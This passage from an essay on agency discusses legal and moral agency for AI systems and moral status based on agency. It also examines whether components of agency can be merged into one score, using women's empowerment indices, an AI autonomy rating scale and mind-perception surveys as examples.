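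For each kind of agency, he then asks whether the agent is an individual or a collective and whether it is human. He considers three of the eight resulting combinations conventional, three contested and two controversial. One conventional combination is the individual human legal agent, such as a competent adult who signs a contract. Another is the collective non-human legal agent, such as a corporation, which qualifies because it can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. The two controversial combinations are the individual non-human legal agent and the individual non-human moral agent, and an AI system would fall into one or both.

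The distinction also limits the priority objection, which is persuasive about moral agency but wrong about legal agency. In morality, we look at what someone intended and was able to do before we decide whether to hold her responsible. In law, legal status often has to come first. A company can't make a contract until the law recognises it as something that can have rights and duties, so being answerable is part of what enables it to act. Enfield's inclusion of entitlement and obligation is therefore hard to fault as an account of legal agency.

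Fourie suggests that lawmakers may eventually want to give some AI systems legal agency. He means systems that pursue goals nobody programmed, in ways that people can't easily detect or adequately trace to a particular human decision. He would want this legal agency to add to the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it. Lawmakers would have to decide which rights and duties such a system should have, and what should happen to it if it broke the rules.

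Strict liability already covers harm that nobody can trace to a human decision. A tiger's keeper must pay for an attack whether or not anyone can show that a decision of hers caused it, and a legislature could make AI developers pay on the same terms. If the aim is only to hold someone accountable, the AI system doesn't need legal agency. The case for legal agency would be stronger if people wanted AI systems to make binding agreements of their own. Even then, a fine would have little effect on a system without money, and demanding reasons from a system would be pointless if its answer didn't affect what it did next.

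### Being owed concern

Philosophers call a responsible being, one who can do wrong, a moral agent. A moral patient is a being with moral status, which means that it can be wronged and that others owe it concern for its own sake. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, and most adults are both. A corporation may be an agent of some kind without being owed concern for its own sake.

Agency could nevertheless matter to moral status. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon deserve moral consideration, either because they are conscious or because they have "robust agency". The argument from agency has two steps. First, a being with sufficiently rich agency may deserve consideration, possibly even if it feels nothing. Second, certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choosing may be enough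 for such agency, and AI systems may soon have them. Long, Sebo and colleagues regard both steps as uncertain, but think the chance is too high to ignore.

The word "robust" matters because bacteria meet the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, yet hardly anyone thinks that killing bacteria wrongs them. Long, Sebo and colleagues distinguish three richer levels of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also consider its own beliefs and desires and endorse or reject them. A rational agent can also assess whether it has good reasons for them.

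Intentional agency mainly requires what Enfield calls control and composition, plus beliefs and desires, which his list leaves in the background. Reflective agency adds something closer to Kockelman's representational agency, or to the component that Dung later called intentionality. Rational agency draws on the same ability to recognise and weigh reasons that people use when they answer for their actions. Subprehension seems unnecessary at every level, because a being could have aims and reflect on them without being good at predicting other people's reactions.

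None of the levels requires anyone to praise the being, blame it or grant it rights. The parliamentary questions to OpenAI are therefore irrelevant to whether its software is owed anything. An AI system could have a rich set of aims while its developer was held responsible for everything it did. Lawmakers could also, for purely practical reasons, give legal duties to a system with no aims of its own.

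The most common objection to this route is that a goal matters morally only if its owner can feel something when it succeeds or fails. If so, even a rational agent would be owed nothing for its own sake unless it was conscious. Those who accept the route can reply that we respect people's considered wishes partly because the wishes are theirs, not only because of how they will feel. For example, we carry out a dead woman's will. But she was conscious when she made it, so we can't infer from this example what we would owe to a being that was never conscious.

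Krause rejects the assumption that agency is the only basis of moral standing, and newborns are a good reason to agree with her. They can't plan or reflect, but we already owe them care. If agency is one basis among others, however, it matters a great deal whether it includes being recognised by other people. Krause discusses Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, whose black narrator keeps trying to act and failing because white society can't see who he is or what he is trying to do. If his claim to moral concern depended on others' willingness to treat him as an agent, they would owe him less because they had refused to see him.

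## Whether the components can be combined into one measure

Anyone who leaves other people's demands out of agency still has to decide whether abilities such as control, planning, foresight and giving reasons add up to a single amount. Those who follow Enfield also have to include rights and duties, which have even less in common with the rest.

### Ranking with and without weights

Suppose researchers could score anyone from 0 to 1 on flexibility and on accountability. A is a resourceful hermit, B is a village official whose neighbours discuss everything she does, and C is a small child.

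| Person | Flexibility | Accountability | Total with equal weights | Total with flexibility weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

C is below both A and B on each component, so she ranks last under any positive weights and also in the partial order, which uses no weights. The partial order does not rank A and B against each other, because the hermit is more flexible and the official is more accountable.

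If flexibility has weight *w* and accountability has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 0.2 + 0.7*w* and B's is 0.8 − 0.4*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 6/11, or about 0.55. A has the higher total when *w* is above that point, and B does when it is below. Two researchers could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether A or B has more agency, if one gives flexibility 50 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 60 per cent.

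Even ranking C last assumes that more of each component means more agency. The case of David, the fundraiser whose neighbours' suspicion restricted what he could safely do, gave us a reason to doubt this for evaluation. If we subtracted accountability instead of adding it, C, the child, would get 0.2 and B, the official, would get −0.4, so the child would have more agency. Ranking without weights means we don't have to decide how much accountability matters, but we still have to decide whether it adds to agency at all.

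Weights also mean little unless the components have comparable units. Suppose a researcher scores flexibility out of 10 but leaves accountability on its old scale. If she simply adds the scores, A gets 9.2 and B gets 4.8. Her choice of units makes flexibility count ten times as much as accountability, though she may think she has treated them equally. Putting both components on a scale from 0 to 1 hides this problem without solving it, because someone still has to decide whether a flexibility score of 1 stands for, for example, the most flexible person in the village or the most flexible person who ever lived.

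The scores may not even measure how far apart people are. If all we know is that A is more flexible than B, and B more flexible than C, we could just as well write their levels as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. With equal weights, A would then score higher than B, 0.55 to 0.50. C would still come last, because a ranking without weights doesn't change when the numbers change, as long as the order on each component stays the same.

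Multiplying the components would remove the problem of units, because changing a component's units would multiply everyone's total by the same number. B would then lead A by 0.32 to 0.18. But a researcher who thought flexibility more important could square it before multiplying, which would put A ahead again. Anything with no accountability would also get a total of zero, so a cat would score the same as a stone. The formula for goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues avoids the problem of weighting components only because it measures just one.

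### An index of women's empowerment

Development agencies often want a single figure anyway to see whether their programmes work. Alkire, who insisted that agency is plural in both concept and measurement, later helped design one. In *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2013) explain how they built an index of the "empowerment, agency, and inclusion" of women in farming, which the US government had commissioned for its Feed the Future programme. The index has ten indicators in five domains: decisions about production, control of resources, control of income, leadership in the community, and use of time.

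Hours of work and ease of speaking in public have no common unit, so Alkire and colleagues scored every indicator as yes or no. A woman's workload is adequate if she worked less than 10.5 hours in the previous 24. She counts as comfortable speaking in public if she can do so for at least one of three purposes, such as protesting against an official's misbehaviour, even "with a great deal of difficulty". Yes-or-no indicators are easy to add, but the results depend on the cut-offs. A woman who worked 10.4 hours passes and one who worked 10.6 fails, while women who worked 11 and 16 hours get the same result.

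The US Agency for International Development fixed the weights before the researchers built the index. Each domain counts for a fifth. Since income has only one indicator, that indicator counts for as much as all three indicators about resources together. The researchers then calculate an inadequacy score for each woman:

*c* = *w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*I*₁₀

Here *I* is 1 if the woman falls short on an indicator and 0 if she does not, and the weights add up to 1. A woman counts as disempowered if *c* is greater than 0.2. A woman who lacks adequate control over income but passes the other nine indicators therefore counts as empowered, but she counts as disempowered if she is also dissatisfied with her leisure time.

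Alkire and colleagues chose this cut-off partly because they wanted the index to track change. If too few women counted as disempowered at the start, there would be little room to record improvement. They made a similar decision about group membership, where being an active member of one group is enough. They had considered asking whether a woman led a group or had a say in its decisions, but almost nobody would have passed. These choices are sensible for a monitoring tool, but they make the line between "empowered" and "disempowered" depend partly on how many people the researchers expected on each side.

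Two further steps turn the individual results into a figure for a region. The first combines the share of women who are empowered, *H*ₑ, with the share who are not, *H*ₚ, and the average adequacy of those who are not, *A*ₑ:

Score for the five domains = *H*ₑ + *H*ₚ × *A*ₑ

If 40 per cent of women are empowered and the others are adequate in 60 per cent of the weighted indicators on average, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.76. This score makes up 90 per cent of the final index, and a measure of equality between women and men in the same household makes up the other 10 per cent. Alkire and colleagues call that division "somewhat arbitrary", though they wanted it to emphasize the five domains.

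The pilot surveys show why a combined measure needs weights. In the Ugandan districts surveyed, 92.9 per cent of women had adequate input into decisions about production, compared with 70.4 per cent in the Bangladeshi districts. But only 55.7 per cent of the Ugandan women had a manageable workload, compared with 81.1 per cent of the Bangladeshi women. Neither group is ahead on both, so anyone ranking them has to decide how much weight to give workload relative to input into production decisions.

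One of the ten indicators, which measures how far people act on their own values, also bears on whether accountability adds to agency. Respondents rate, from 1 to 4, how true it is that they act as they do to avoid getting into trouble, to stop others thinking poorly of them, or because they personally think it right. The researchers multiply the answers by −2, −1 and 3 respectively and add them up. Fear of other people's judgement thus lowers a woman's score, but Enfield lists openness to that judgement as a component of agency. The two are compatible, since someone can be open to blame without acting out of fear of it. But a measure that added points for exposure to blame and subtracted points for worrying about it would need a good explanation of how they differ.

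### What happens when the weights change

Researchers later made a version of the index for individual projects. *Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)* (Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues, 2019) divides it into intrinsic, instrumental and collective agency. Roughly, these are a woman's confidence and values, what she can do, and what she can do with others. This version gives equal weight to each indicator rather than to each domain.

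Giving components equal weights is not neutral, because someone must first decide which units should be equal. Seymour, Faas and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Country Validation and Sensitivity Analysis of the Project-Level Women's Empowerment*, shortened a women's empowerment index to ten indicators and gave each a tenth of the total weight, since they had no prior reason to consider any indicator more important than the others. Only one indicator, group membership, concerns collective agency, so that domain counts for a tenth of the total. If the three domains had equal weights instead, it would count for a third.

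They also tested whether the choice of weights mattered, using surveys taken before or during six farming projects in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Mali, and again afterwards. They compared equal weights with a statistical method that gives less weight to indicators that correlate highly with others, because such indicators add less new information. With both methods, the projects had a statistically significant effect on women's and men's empowerment scores. With equal weights, the projects also appeared to narrow the gap between women and men in the same household and to help more households reach parity. With the statistical weights, neither of these two effects was significant.

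The choice of weights made little difference to one conclusion but a large difference to another. Seymour and colleagues still recommend equal weights, because they are easier to explain and don't change between projects. Statistical weights depend on the sample, so the same woman could get a different score if researchers surveyed her with different neighbours. This is a good practical reason to prefer equal weights, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

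The choice of indicators and cut-offs mattered even more. When Seymour and colleagues applied an earlier, shorter version of the index to the same surveys, 57 per cent of the women counted as empowered, compared with only 23 per cent on the revised project-level version. The difference is mainly due to the revised version's additional indicators and stricter cut-offs, although the samples also differ slightly because some women had not answered every question. Women had a higher average score on the revised version than on the pilot version it replaced (0.59 compared with 0.56), but fewer of them counted as empowered (23 per cent compared with 26 per cent). Whether these women appear to have more agency on the revised version than on the pilot therefore depends on whether one compares the average scores or the shares above the cut-off.

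Seymour and colleagues call weighting a "key normative choice", meaning that it depends on what people consider important. If so, the weights need not be arbitrary, since a government that cares equally about women's income and time can say so and weight them equally. But its total then measures how far women have what the government wants them to have. A government with other priorities could rank the same women differently, and neither would be mistaken about their agency.

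### Fourteen scores for an AI system

Researchers who measure AI systems face the same choices with much less data. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: how far a system thinks without being prompted, keeps its memory and identity over time, uses its surroundings, takes the initiative with people, creates things on its own, understands itself and sets its own goals. Each dimension gets an "Active" rating for what the system does during a task or conversation that a user has started and an "Ambient" rating for what it does when nobody is using it. Presgraves averages each set of seven ratings but never merges the two averages.

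| System | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, an AI companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Averaging the seven ratings already combines several components into one number. Presgraves acknowledges that the average assumes equal gaps between levels and equal weights for the dimensions, and that nobody has established either. For instance, a system reaches level 2 if it follows a fixed schedule, level 3 if it adapts to its circumstances, and level 4 if it starts things on the basis of its own internal state. There is no obvious reason to treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Presgraves therefore regards the separate ratings as more meaningful than the averages.

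Those ratings let us rank ten of the fifteen pairs of systems without weights, because one system in each of those pairs is at least as high as the other on all fourteen ratings. Airi is at least as high as every other system on every rating, and Hermes is at least as high as every system except Airi. The five pairs we can't rank this way all include Siri or ChatGPT. Claude Code, for example, has higher Active ratings than Siri on four dimensions, but Siri is one level higher on temporal persistence, which includes remembering things from one session to the next.

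Some of the unsettled pairs would hardly trouble a defender of the single scale, because their order changes only under weights that nobody is likely to propose. On the Active ratings, Siri would overtake Claude Code only if temporal persistence counted more than five times as much as each of the other dimensions. Manus has a higher Active average than ChatGPT but a lower Ambient one. If we combined the two averages, Manus would still rank higher unless the Active average counted for less than a seventh of the total. The hermit and the official are a much harder case, because their order changes when the weights are close to equal.

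The ratings themselves are a bigger source of doubt than the weights. The paper discloses that Presgraves developed Airi and rated all six systems alone. To score 4 in the Ambient band, a system must remain active without a prompt, scheduled trigger or outside event. Airi runs on a timer, but Presgraves argues that the timer only gives it computing time and that its internal state determines what it does with that time. A rater who rejected this distinction would lower the affected ratings from 4 to 2. If all six of Airi's Ambient 4s were lowered, its lead over Hermes would shrink from 2 points to about 0.3. With the original ratings, no choice of weights could bring the lead below 1.

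### A picture instead of a number

Patil and Rovenskaya (2024), in *Agency for Sustainable Development*, advise against combining the dimensions. Their report for the UN Development Programme distinguishes four types of human agency. Primary agency is the pursuit of basic needs such as food and safety, and economic agency is the pursuit of further material wants. Socio-political agency is the ability to affect social and political circumstances, including the course of one's own life. Sustainable agency is the ability to intentionally benefit others, including future generations and other species.

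They reviewed existing indices, including measures of press freedom and happiness, and found none that covered all four types of agency. They recommend a chart that shows several patterns. In what they call "malfunctional" agency, for example, economic agency is high and sustainable agency is low. In "transformative" agency, the other three types are high and people voluntarily limit their economic agency.

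A total would hide this difference. It would also count more economic agency as better, but Patil and Rovenskaya don't want economic agency to be as high as possible, since they blame its unlimited pursuit for much of the damage to the environment. They suggest measuring a country's economic agency by its GDP, and its sustainable agency, very roughly, by 1 divided by the product of GDP and the carbon intensity of GDP. If an economy doubles while its carbon intensity stays the same, the first measure doubles and the second halves. GDP times carbon intensity is the country's total emissions, so a small country would do well on the second measure just by being small.

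Patil and Rovenskaya advise keeping the four types of agency separate, but they also cautiously suggest a way to combine them. They draw the types as the axes of a spider diagram and suggest that the area inside each shape could serve as one indicator. However, the area depends on the order of the axes. With four equally spaced axes, it is half of (*a* + *c*) × (*b* + *d*), where *a* and *c* are the levels on opposite axes, as are *b* and *d*. A community might have full primary and sustainable agency, scored as 1, and none of the other two types. If the two full axes are next to each other, the area is 0.5. If they are opposite each other, the shape collapses to a line and the area is zero, as if the community had no agency. Patil and Rovenskaya say the idea needs more careful consideration, and their original advice is better.

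### If the components rise and fall together

The best empirical argument for a single score is that the components of agency may be strongly correlated, in which case most reasonable ways of weighting them would give similar totals. If two components have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, a single score can capture (1 + *r*)/2 of their combined variation. That is 95 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and 72 per cent for a correlation of 0.44.

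The second figure is closer to what Alkire and colleagues found among their indicators. Nearly all the correlations were below 0.44, and the two highest were below 0.67. A single score for women's agency in farming would therefore lose a good deal of information. But we can't infer that the components of agency are weakly correlated in general, because people who design an index have reasons to leave out indicators that closely track others, and this lowers the correlations among those that remain. Seymour and colleagues, for instance, dropped membership in influential groups partly because it correlated highly with membership in any group.

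Psychologists have found much stronger correlations in how people perceive minds. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports the survey of 13 characters that divided the mind into agency and experience. Its 2,040 respondents compared the characters on 18 mental capacities. They were 30 years old on average and most often white, female and with some college education. The researchers averaged the results for each character and used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of measurements that rise and fall together.

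Two factors accounted for 97 per cent of the variation. The larger one, experience, included 11 capacities, such as hunger, fear and joy. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* reports that the other, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Three of these roughly match the three parts of Enfield's flexibility, since self-control resembles control, planning resembles composition, and recognising emotions helps in foreseeing reactions. If these capacities varied together in agents as they do in people's judgements, a single number would measure flexibility quite accurately.

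The first factor alone accounted for 88 per cent of the variation, so a defender of the single scale could argue that even one score for the whole mind would be good enough. That score could be accurate on average and still mislead us about some of the cases we argue over. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), respondents thought God could act morally but had little capacity to feel. They gave a fetus and a man in a persistent vegetative state little agency but placed both around the middle for experience.

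Later studies found different numbers of factors. Weisman and others surveyed over 1,000 people in four studies and found three groups of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. In a passage that Bownds (2017) quotes, they say that each group contains aspects of both experience and agency. On this analysis, people don't see agency as a single group of capacities. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023), with 181 participants, again found two factors.

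The disagreement may partly reflect what the researchers compared. Gray and colleagues looked for capacities that vary together from one character to another. If we compare a dead person with a living adult, memory and embarrassment will seem closely connected, because the adult has both and the dead person has neither. If we ask many people about one robot, some may credit it with memory but not embarrassment, so the two capacities will seem less connected. Weisman and others accept that the original two factors may describe how people distinguish one being from another, but consider it premature to conclude that people divide mental life in this way. The Stanford Daily's *Psychologists explore how people conceive of human experience* reports that Weisman's team found the same three groups whether participants judged a being alone or compared it with others. So the number of factors can't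 depend only on whether participants make comparisons, though it may still depend on whether researchers analyse differences between beings or between people's answers about the same being.

These studies measured how people perceive agents, not what the agents can do. Respondents rated God, whom nobody can test, and judged a robot from a picture and a short description. People may group planning with self-control because the two occur together, or because they assume that a being clever enough to plan must also be able to restrain itself. To find out which, researchers would have to test planning and self-control separately in the same agents and see how strongly the results correlate. If the correlation were high among adults, a single score might be good enough to compare adults with one another, but researchers would have to repeat the tests on robots before using that score to compare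 an adult with a robot.
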